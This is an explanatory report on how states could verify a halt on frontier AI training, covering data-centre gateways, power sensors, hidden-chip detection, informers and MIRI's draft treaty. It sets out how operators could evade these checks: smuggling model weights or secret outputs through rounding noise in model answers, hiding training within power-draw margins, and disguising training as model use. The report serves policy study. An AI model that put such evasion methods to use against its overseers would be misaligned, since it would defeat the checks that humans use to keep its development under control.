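This method tests whether undeclared results are leaving the building, so a secret training run could still take place inside. The finished model would be hard to smuggle out if the gateway is the only way out, and other inspectors would have to make sure that nobody carries out a disk or installs a hidden transmitter. The method also does little to stop someone from using a secret model inside the building, because a short answer to an important question is much easier to smuggle out than the model.

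The largest remaining leak is in the models' answers. Chips can add the same numbers in different orders, with slightly different rounding, so a rerun sometimes produces a different word. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small deviations, which a cheat could use to hide information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each would leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the chips are fully busy and the cheat controls all the answers.

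Exactly repeatable answers would stop most of the leak. A rerun can reproduce an answer exactly if it uses the same hardware, software and grouping of requests, and in April 2026 DeepSeek published software that is meant to guarantee this with little loss of speed. An agreement could therefore require declared data centres to use such software and to record how they grouped customers' requests.

Devices on the cables between chips inside the data centre would monitor more of the computation and could reveal an undeclared training run while it was happening. But those cables carry far more data, and Baker and colleagues expect that engineers would have to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips to tap all of it.

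### Measuring electricity

Sensors on the power supply have the advantage of reading no data and running none of the owner's software. Every operation uses energy, so inspectors might hope to detect undeclared work by subtracting the energy used for declared work from the total.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that this subtraction proves little by itself. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because the chip can work with more or less precise numbers. Even at one level of precision, the energy varied by a factor of two depending on the numbers being multiplied. Inspectors who don't know how much energy the declared work used have to allow for the highest plausible amount. If the work used less, the operator could have used the difference for hidden work.

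The researchers calculated how much hidden work a power meter could not rule out, as a fraction of the chip's full capacity at the declared precision. Let *h* be the share of this capacity that the declared work uses. The unexplained energy is enough for hidden work of up to about 2.14*h* + 0.26. The unused time is enough for up to 2(1 − *h*), because the hidden work could use less precise numbers and run twice as fast. Hidden work has to fit within both limits, which are equal at *h* = 0.42, where each is 1.16. A meter alone could therefore miss more work than the chip can do at the declared precision in the whole period. This is a cautious upper bound, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of the chip's full capacity.

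The bound falls to 0.059 in the most favourable case, where inspectors can rerun the declared work under the same conditions, so power meters are much more useful when combined with reruns. If the 0.059 bound held for all 100,000 chips in the example, inspectors could still miss about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. They could then enforce a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP over that period, but not one of 10²⁵.

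Sensors may also reveal what kind of work a chip is doing, because training a model and running it draw current in different patterns. In 2026, two teams (Gargiulo and Kulp, and Rahman and Tajdari) taught programs to recognise training and reported accuracies of 97 and 98 per cent. Detection fell to between 43 and 88 per cent on some disguised training that the programs had not seen before, although Gargiulo and Kulp raised theirs back to at least 98 per cent by adding another test.

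In November, Kimpson (2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*) recorded the current that one Nvidia H200 chip drew during permitted work, and had a program raise an alarm whenever the current later looked different. The program needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

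The weak point is the original recording. If the owner secretly trained a model while inspectors were making the recording, the program would accept training as normal, and nothing in its later behaviour would reveal the mistake. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the program with training they had arranged themselves. In Kimpson's experiment, the program still passed some of these tests when it could no longer detect better-hidden training, so the test cases must closely resemble the permitted work.

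The experiment also used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector. A false alarm every 8.8 hours on each of 100,000 chips would mean more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips before they suspected anything. Even a correct alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which could be an honest mistake. Kimpson therefore recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

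### When training looks like use

All of these methods work best against pretraining, in which chips process existing text and constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, a model first writes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the chips then adjust the weights. Writing an attempt is the same operation as answering a customer, and it can take up most of the compute. The weights could be adjusted in another building, in which case every chip in the declared data centre would be running an existing model while its attempts were used to train the next one.

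Several of the checks would then miss the training. Snapshots would match a declared model, and a rerun would confirm that the model wrote the text but not show what the text was for. Shavit's idea of handing over hashes of the training data in advance is also hard to apply here, as he noted, because the data do not exist until the model writes them.

Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. Suppose the owner divides its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. If each chip writes 2,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, a group needs to send only about one megabyte a second. Corrections to a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, come to 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send at that rate. Large pretraining runs need such exchanges constantly,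 so they would become impractically slow. A group could still train alone, but in a year it would manage only about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

However, the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning are ordinary text, which passes easily through the slow connection. The limit would still delay an owner who wanted to keep improving the model on those chips, because each revised version would take days to arrive. But it would not stop the owner from using the text to train a different model elsewhere.

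An agreement could count the compute that produced such text as part of the training run. Inspectors would then need to know where the text went. A program in the mutually verified data centre could search the recorded requests for signs of training, such as thousands of attempts at the same task, and report only whether it found any. But honest customers also test products this way, and some buy a model's answers to train their own. A positive result would therefore often give inspectors a reason to question the owner, but not proof of a violation. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining and accept that a future agreement may also have to cover later training and use.

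### Limits on research and algorithms

Some supporters of a halt would also like to restrict research into better training methods, because algorithmic progress lets developers get the same capabilities with less compute, which makes any compute threshold less effective. Such a restriction would be much harder to verify than a limit on compute. Harack and colleagues note that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset. A new method may fit into a few pages of text or a researcher's memory, and it is easy to copy.

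Experiments often need few chips. One that used 10²² FLOP would occupy 29 of the 100,000 chips for ten days. Inspectors would have to examine nearly 10,000 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 29, and they would still have to recognise the experiment as forbidden. Checking a compute threshold requires them to count operations, which they may be able to do without learning anything else, but checking a ban on a line of research requires someone to work out what a piece of code is for, and the code is one of the things its owner most wants to hide. Even someone who can read the code may not be able to tell its purpose, since a method that makes existing models cheaper to run may also make the next one cheaper to train.

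Large experiments are an exception, because they leave the same traces as training runs. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could restrict experiments that use a lot of computing power, along with chip production, if they needed more time. They doubt that any verification system could keep AI below a fixed level of capability indefinitely as the number of chips grows and methods improve. They think verification should ensure that governments understand the newest capabilities and use them for defence before those capabilities spread.

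### Equipment that either side might have altered

A data centre's owner fears that the inspectors' sensors contain hidden microphones or switches for sabotage, and the inspectors fear that the owner has replaced the sensors with ones that hide violations. Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same devices, with simple, public designs. Each side could then scan the devices and take a random sample apart.

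Sampling reassures inspectors more than it reassures owners. A large violation involves many chips, so inspectors can find it by checking a few. But a spy may need only one doctored device to steal a model, and a random sample would probably miss it. Owners therefore also need physical limits on what the devices can transmit, such as no internet connection.

In the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed, each side brings its own processor, so the two sides don't have to trust a shared one. A passive splitter, an optical part with no software, sends a copy of the light in a cable to the other side's equipment. This lets the owner confirm that the inspectors receive correct hashes and nothing else, and lets the inspectors confirm that the owner has not tampered with the hashes on their way out.

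The gateway also needs random numbers to overwrite the address labels, and whoever chose them could hide messages in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

The AI chips are harder to deal with because their designs are complex and rerunning a job exactly may require the same type of chip. In a 2026 review, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues concluded, according to Cankaya and colleagues, that no single method of verifying chip manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Inspectors could have the owner convert its code to run on chips the inspectors trust, but the results would match only approximately. They could also imitate the owner's chips in software, but an expert interviewed by Baker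 and colleagues estimated the computational overhead at around 10,000 times, which makes this impractical for all but very small tests.

### How long the equipment would take to build

Most of the equipment governments would need to check a declared data centre currently exists only as a design or in a laboratory.

| Method | State of development | Estimated time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspectors visiting the site** | Available now | Mostly staff |
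| **Slow connections between groups of chips** | Existing technology with small changes | Some rewiring, then continuous monitoring |
| **Secure records made by the chips** | Early versions exist, probably not secure against a state | Up to $120 billion to replace 4 million chips at $30,000 each |
| **Secure processors beside existing chips** | Proposed | Under two years to design and test one version, according to Scher and Thiergart |
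| **Gateway on outside cables** | Designed, not yet built | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration, according to Cankaya and colleagues |
| **Power and current sensors** | Tested on single chips | Perhaps one sensor per chip, so millions in all |
| **Mutually verified data centre and narrow-purpose devices** | Proposed | A few years of serious effort, according to Harack and colleagues |

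Owners would also face running costs, because they would have to store records until the inspectors had finished with them, pause chips for snapshots and pay for reruns. Shavit expected these costs to grow in proportion to an owner's total compute, and thought owners would accept an overhead of 1 per cent far more readily than one of 20 per cent.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules for data centres in 2025 but could do so after five years of serious work. The United States and China have not begun that work together. The judgement is optimistic given its pessimistic assumptions, which are that developers can spread training over many small data centres, that algorithms improve rapidly, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work.

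Scher and Thiergart think that, in the meantime, states could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 feasibility study, rates physical inspection as ready for use, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Deeper access also worsens the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn things that help their own side's developers.

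Crude checks might be good enough at first. Over 100 days, the 100,000 chips provide 10 million chip-days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 2.9 million. Inspectors who could account for a little over 71 per cent of the chips' time would know that the owner had not completed such a run there. If the state had ten data centres of this size and could divide the run between them, inspectors would have to account for 97 per cent at each. If better training methods cut the compute needed by 16x a year, then after two years inspectors would have to account for 99.9 per cent even at a single site.

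## Finding an undeclared AI project

Inspectors could account for every chip in a state's declared data centres and still miss an undeclared data centre. How serious that gap is depends on what a hidden project could achieve and how long it could run before anyone found it.

### What 10,000 hidden chips could do

Suppose a state hides 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that most leading developers used in 2023. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the example again assumes that training uses 40 per cent of that speed. In a year (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) the chips perform

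10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

OpenAI used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, so the hidden site could repeat that training in about two months. Each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses about 1.4 kW, so the whole site needs about 14 MW.

That is small for a data centre. xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranked in September 2026 as the largest AI data centre in operation, has nearly 70 times the capacity, at about 946 MW. It is also normal for an industrial site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses among the places that use this much power around the clock. The 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified average 75 MW.

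The next table gives the same calculation for smaller and larger sites. The last column is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's account of the cooling equipment each size of site needs.

| Hidden H100s | FLOP in a year | Power | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Cooling visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.14 MW | 79 years | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
| **1,000** | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 MW | 8 years | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
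| **10,000** | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 14 MW | 9 to 10 months | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant |
| **100,000** | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 140 MW | 1 month | About ten times as much |

Newer chips would allow a smaller site. Nvidia's B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so 4,000 B200s could replace the 10,000 H100s. At roughly 2 kW each, they would need about 8 MW. A less skilled team that used only 20 per cent of the chips' speed would take twice as long as one that used 40 per cent.

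A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would violate many proposed treaties, but it would not put its owner ahead, because leading developers have already trained models with more compute. A hidden project becomes dangerous if it has far more chips, far more time or much better methods.

### Counting the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are hidden. For each task, they ask how small a site can become before the known methods fail, and they conclude that the methods for finding hidden chips fail first.

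New chips would be easier to track than existing ones, because so few factories make them that inspectors could follow each chip from the production line to a declared data centre. A secret factory able to make frontier chips would currently be too big and complex to hide. If this tracking worked, inspectors would mainly have to search for hidden chips once, when the agreement began.

By then, however, companies will have sold millions of chips. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, but it has matched only about 15 per cent to particular large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. To rule out a hidden stock of 10,000, investigators would have to account for 99.95 per cent of the total.

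Chip smuggling into China is the best evidence of what such accounting misses. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and perhaps a third of China's. A government that obtained one in 66 of them would have the 10,000 in the example.

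Epoch AI's estimate combines two methods. One adds up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then allows for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each seems to handle. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, have ranges that overlap with Epoch AI's.

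The weakest point in Epoch AI's estimate is its assumption that the authorities and journalists have found about a quarter of the diverted chips. Its range is 10 to 80 per cent, and it based the figure partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Courts have yet to test most of the allegations, but the individual cases are large. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Allen, a technology policy researcher who testified to Congress in 2025, cited eight smuggling networks that had each shown journalists evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

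Checks by the manufacturer don't always help. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to inspect the installation in person, yet Epoch AI counts its 2,400 chips as smuggled. The Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips may have an innocent explanation, but that many chips could equip the hidden data centre five times over.

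These cases are an imperfect guide to cheating under a treaty. Reselling the chips is legal in China, so American officials had no help there, whereas a treaty would oblige China to admit inspectors. But grey-market traders have to advertise for customers, which is how reporters found them. A government collecting chips for its own use would not need to advertise.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips once inspectors have found them, either with cameras and visits or by having the chips report their location. To check a chip's location, a server sends it a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. Using servers in several places can narrow down the location. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracts the key can reply from somewhere else.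 If a chip stops replying, inspectors know it may be missing, but they still have to find it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about the search. Its Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control the chip supply and let AI advance at an agreed pace. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, the group thinks the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips from customer records and the size of data centres. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, say about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare.

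Even if 98.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips were accounted for, about 300,000 would remain hidden, and these could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in ten days. As the world's stock grows, the same 1.5 per cent amounts to more chips, so an agreement that allows more chips needs more accurate accounting.

### Satellite and infrared images

Inspectors who know that chips are missing can look for the building that houses them. Satellites can search without the suspected state's permission, and cooling equipment is the most useful sign. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres, the size of a supermarket, but gives off as much heat as a far larger building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of tall cooling towers beside a small building therefore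 stands out.

Smaller data centres are harder to identify by their cooling equipment. At a site with 1,000 chips, the chillers look like those of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, in the test, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones.

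Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their detection limit rests on this single open study. Intelligence agencies may do much better, but nobody in the test was trying to hide a site. If an owner were trying, they think inspectors could not rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be hard to conceal.

False alarms slow the search. If a program examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 1,000 innocent sites to eliminate. Infrared images could show which flagged sites give off heat, but factories give off heat too. Aircraft and drones take much sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace to them.

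Satellite images are better at revealing construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, and found that company announcements did not always match what was happening at the sites. But construction can be quick. xAI installed the first 100,000 chips at Colossus in about four months, in an existing factory building.

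Data centers in unusual places may need specialized equipment that can reveal them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could in principle train models on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but that this would be much harder than the alternatives. Heat would rarely reveal such a site once it was running. Observers would have a better chance of finding it during construction, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables can be tracked.

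### Electricity records

The hidden site would use about 0.12 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 0.001 per cent of China's electricity, which is too little to notice in national totals. Inspectors would need individual customers' records, where they could look for electricity use that stays high and steady day and night, unlike that of an office or shop.

Looking for large, steady electricity loads narrows the search but leaves many candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably misses some in China. Cryptocurrency mines have a similar steady load. Visiting a few thousand large electricity customers would be practical if governments cooperated, but lowering the threshold to 0.1 MW would add millions of ordinary businesses.

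Electricity records belong to utilities, which a suspected government may own or control. The government could withhold or alter the records, or generate the power itself. Electricity data are therefore much more useful for exposing a private project in a cooperative country than for exposing a government's own project.

This method also becomes less effective as AI computers become more efficient. They have been doing about a third more work per watt each year. If this continues, in about 14 months a new site could do the same work as the 14 MW site on less than 10 MW, which is below the size at which Clymer's program worked.

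### Spreading a project over several sites

An AI project can be spread across several sites. In distributed training, separate groups of chips work on different parts of the training data and regularly exchange updates to the model. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because several sites, each too small to attract attention, could train a model together.

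The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, had to close such a gap in its own draft treaty. The draft requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of training a model across many unregistered clusters connected over the internet. The results led MIRI to add a memory limit equal to the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and makes it require five times as many sites. These figures are uncertain because the simulation extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried.

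More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If inspectors have a 15 per cent chance of finding each of ten sites, they have an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one. For ten sites to be as safe as a single site with a 50 per cent chance of discovery, the cheat would have to reduce the chance at each to below 7 per cent. Splitting a project therefore helps the cheat only if small sites are much harder to find than a large one.

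Finding one site may not expose the rest, because its owner can deny that it belongs to a larger network. MIRI would rely on surprise inspections to find evidence of links between sites, and on reports from technicians. A network of tens of thousands of sites needs people to install and repair the machines, and any of them could report it.

### Intelligence, scientists and informers

The layers of verification that rely on people are intelligence work, interviews and whistleblower programmes. Governments could start using them quickly because they need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

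Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, break into computers and recruit people inside a project. They have found secret facilities before. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, which American officials said they had been watching for years. The plant had not yet begun to enrich uranium. But an agency that knows about a site may keep quiet to protect its sources. If it reveals the site, other states may not believe it, and the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 give them reason to ask for proof.

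Scientists can reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. This sign is less useful for AI, because AI companies already keep much of their researchers' work secret. But relatively few people have the necessary skills. MIRI's researchers estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to progress. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of where several hundred people work, though a state could also train new researchers.

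Inspectors can interview those scientists and compare their accounts. How well this works depends on whether people who know about the project can lie convincingly and whether honest ones dare to talk. In 2002 the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. An AI agreement would need similar rights. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors might help, but warn that governments could abuse them.

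A whistleblower programme offers rewards and protection to people who report violations. If each of 200 people in a project independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 87 per cent. If each person's chance is 0.1 per cent, it falls to 18 per cent.

Nobody knows the right value of *p*, and states choose loyal people for secret work, which lowers it. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but no defector exposed it until more than 15 years after it expanded. Soviet scientists had no safe way to report anything, whereas a treaty could provide foreign contacts, asylum and money. A government could still keep *p* very low by threatening informers' relatives.

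Automation would reduce *n*. If AI agents did most of the research, so that 40 people could do the work of 200, the 87 per cent would fall to 33 per cent. The project would also need fewer of the well-known scientists whose movements inspectors might notice. A state that kept a copy of a frontier model from before the agreement would have AI agents from the start, although running them would use some of its hidden chips.

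Researchers have proposed far more ways to find covert AI projects than they have tested. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that AI research has stopped, including a group aimed at covert projects. It ranks them by an informal assessment of their benefits and drawbacks.

### A secret state programme and a private group

A government can hide its own project from nearly every detection method except satellites, foreign intelligence and records kept abroad. It controls the airspace, the police and often the electricity companies, and it has military sites that foreigners cannot normally enter. The methods it can block can therefore all fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates would make the search look more reliable than it is. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how the United States and China would check each other's domestic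 enforcement, which is the hardest part of the problem.

A private group lacks the protection of a state project. A large company or a rich criminal organisation could afford 10,000 H100s, which cost $300 million at $30,000 each, before the building and power. But the group must buy from suppliers who keep records, take electricity from a utility and hire people who could report it to the police. If the host government wants to enforce the agreement, it can search the premises as soon as it has a lead.

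A private project is hard to find when a government tolerates it or when it is in a country outside the agreement. Chip-smuggling networks operate under these conditions, and their success suggests that a treaty would need active help from the countries where chips end up, as well as promises from the countries that make them.

A private group might also rent chips under a false description instead of buying them. Its work would then take place inside a declared data centre, where inspectors would have to detect it by checking what the chips compute.

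### How long a hidden project would need

The AI Futures Project calculates that a state with the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage. It reasons that researchers need computing power to test ideas, so a project with few chips improves its methods slowly and falls far behind open projects. The group acknowledges substantial uncertainty, and its members had different intuitions.

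For a simpler calculation, suppose that AGI would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, though nobody knows the real figure, and that the project's improvements to its methods cut this by a factor of *g* each year. A project with few chips should improve its methods before starting the main training run. Waiting lets it finish sooner as long as each week of delay shortens the run by more than a week, which is true while the run would last longer than 1/ln *g* years. The fastest plan is therefore to start once the run's length has fallen to 1/ln *g* years, or immediately if it is already shorter.

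| | Methods improve 1.5x a year | 3x a year | 16x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total time with 10,000 H100s** | 11 years | 5 years | 2.3 years |
| **Total time with 300,000 H100s** | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| **Length of the final run** | 2.5 years | 11 months | 4 months |

With 300,000 chips, every figure in the table is well below ten years. At the slowest rate, a hidden project would take ten years only if AGI needed about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 20 times the assumed amount. The AI Futures Project's estimate may be right, but it depends heavily on the hidden researchers making slow progress. They would progress faster if open projects kept publishing better methods, or if AI could do most of the research with few experiments.

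Old chips would remain useful throughout a halt. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, finds that developers have kept using each generation for frontier training for about four years. Hidden chips would go out of date more slowly during a halt, because nobody would be using better ones to train larger models. They would wear out, but if a tenth failed each year while training methods became three times as efficient each year, the remaining chips could do 2.7 times as much useful training as the year before.

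### How much warning there would be

Suppose governments have a 50 per cent chance of finding a project in any given year, and need three months to confirm the finding and stop the work before the training run ends. Neither figure is based on evidence, because nobody has yet caught a secret AI project of this kind.

If the project spends a year on construction before an 11-month training run, governments have about 20 months to find it in time and a 68 per cent chance of doing so. If the state hid working chips in an existing building before it signed, there is no construction to notice. Governments that can detect only the run itself have a 37 per cent chance of finding it in time. That chance falls to 7 per cent if methods improve 16x a year and the run takes four months.

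In the two-state game, a state would hold back only if the chance of detection was at least one third when racing alone was worth 4, and at least 78 per cent when it was worth 10. The 68 per cent chance of detection is therefore enough to restrain a state that fears its own AGI or sees only a modest gain in getting it first, but not one that expects a decisive victory. To reach 78 per cent within the same 20 months, governments would need to find about 60 per cent of hidden projects each year.

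They could also respond faster. If they needed only one month to act, their chance of stopping the 11-month run with no construction phase would rise from 37 to 44 per cent. Their chance of stopping the four-month run would still be less than one in five. Once methods improve that quickly, an agreement would therefore have to keep the number of hidden chips very low from the start.

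## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence, and deterrence as an alternative

MIRI's governance team drafted a treaty in November 2025, and one of its central aims is to keep the number of hidden chips very low from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 articles, the reasons for them and a list of the older treaties they borrow from. The team thinks nobody knows how to align superintelligence and that building it too soon could kill everyone, so they want a halt that could last for decades. They admit that no government is ready to sign, and offer the text as a goal to work towards.

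*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, had already drafted a moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could test a model for that ability before training it, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The draft is meant to stop development before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research.

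### Two governments with a veto

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries and could act only when all its members agreed. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would register chips, check how owners used them and classify research. It would pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments, which would also keep gathering their own intelligence. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

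Scher and colleagues give the two countries this position because most frontier development happens there, and a small council can change the rules quickly. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading chips, could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

### The limits on training

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10²² FLOP** | No approval needed |
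| **10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP** | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
| **Above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Banned |
| **Further training of models older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP** | Banned |

The ban's compute limit is below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the limit allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models, partly because many are open-weight, but could not substantially retrain them. The technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

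Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They set the limit low because they think setting it too high is far more dangerous than setting it too low. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that they generally set lower thresholds than existing laws. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses 10²⁵ FLOP, but only to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Regulators can still examine a worrying model later if that threshold is too high, but a treaty with too high a limit may already have permitted the model it was meant to prevent.

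A low limit also leaves a temporary margin for better methods. If methods improve 3x a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve in 4.2 years what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. At 16x a year, that will take 20 months. Scher and colleagues chose their limit for the methods of mid-2025. Even at the slower rate, a run at that limit could have matched DeepSeek-V3 by mid-2026, so negotiators starting now would probably need a lower one.

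### Gathering the chips

Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴, or 18 days and five years at the slower chip speed used in the earlier examples. MIRI has since added the memory limit described above.

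Under the draft treaty, companies could keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they were, while owners of small clusters would move them to a monitored building and use them remotely. The draft sets targets for how soon the authorities should find and monitor clusters of each size, starting with the largest.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target |
|---|---|---|
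| **100,000** | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| **10,000** | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| **1,000** | 12 days | Day 10 |
| **100** | 117 days | Day 100 |
| **16** | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last target conflicts with the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. Two years is more believable, because Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

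Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also cap yearly production, so that no state could stockpile chips before leaving the treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that counting only new chips would not be enough, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. Some people think it would be enough, since new chips will soon outnumber the old ones.

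If the technical body could not tell what a group of chips was computing, the owner would have to switch them off. This could be the most expensive rule in the draft, because much of the equipment for checking a data centre's work is still at the laboratory stage. Unless inspectors relied at first on visits and slow connections between chips, large amounts of AI hardware would stand idle.

### One suspected violation

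Suppose American analysts suspect that a factory in a member state outside the Council contains 10,000 unregistered H100s. The United States notifies that state, the Council and the head of the technical body. The state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. It replies that the factory's cooling towers serve a chemical plant, but the Americans don't believe this explanation.

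They ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. If the United States and China both agree, the state must open the factory within 24 hours. Meanwhile, foreign officials may watch the building and search anyone who leaves. Both the accuser and the accused must have approved the inspectors. If the Council takes a day to decide, the inspectors arrive about a week after the complaint.

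In that week the chips could perform 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the limit. But a model trained with that much compute would be no great threat while people can download stronger ones. The same chips would need nearly four months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the procedure could interrupt it if the analysts became suspicious early enough.

If the inspectors find the chips, the Council can demand that the state surrender them, call for sanctions, or recommend a "Protective Action". This could be a cyberattack, a seizure of chips or, as a last resort, a military strike. The attacking state must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

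If the factory were in China, Beijing could veto the inspection and any finding that it had broken the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model for challenge inspections, avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. Under MIRI's draft, the Americans would have only their own intelligence and the right to take a Protective Action without the Council's permission. They could then veto any finding that they had misused that right.

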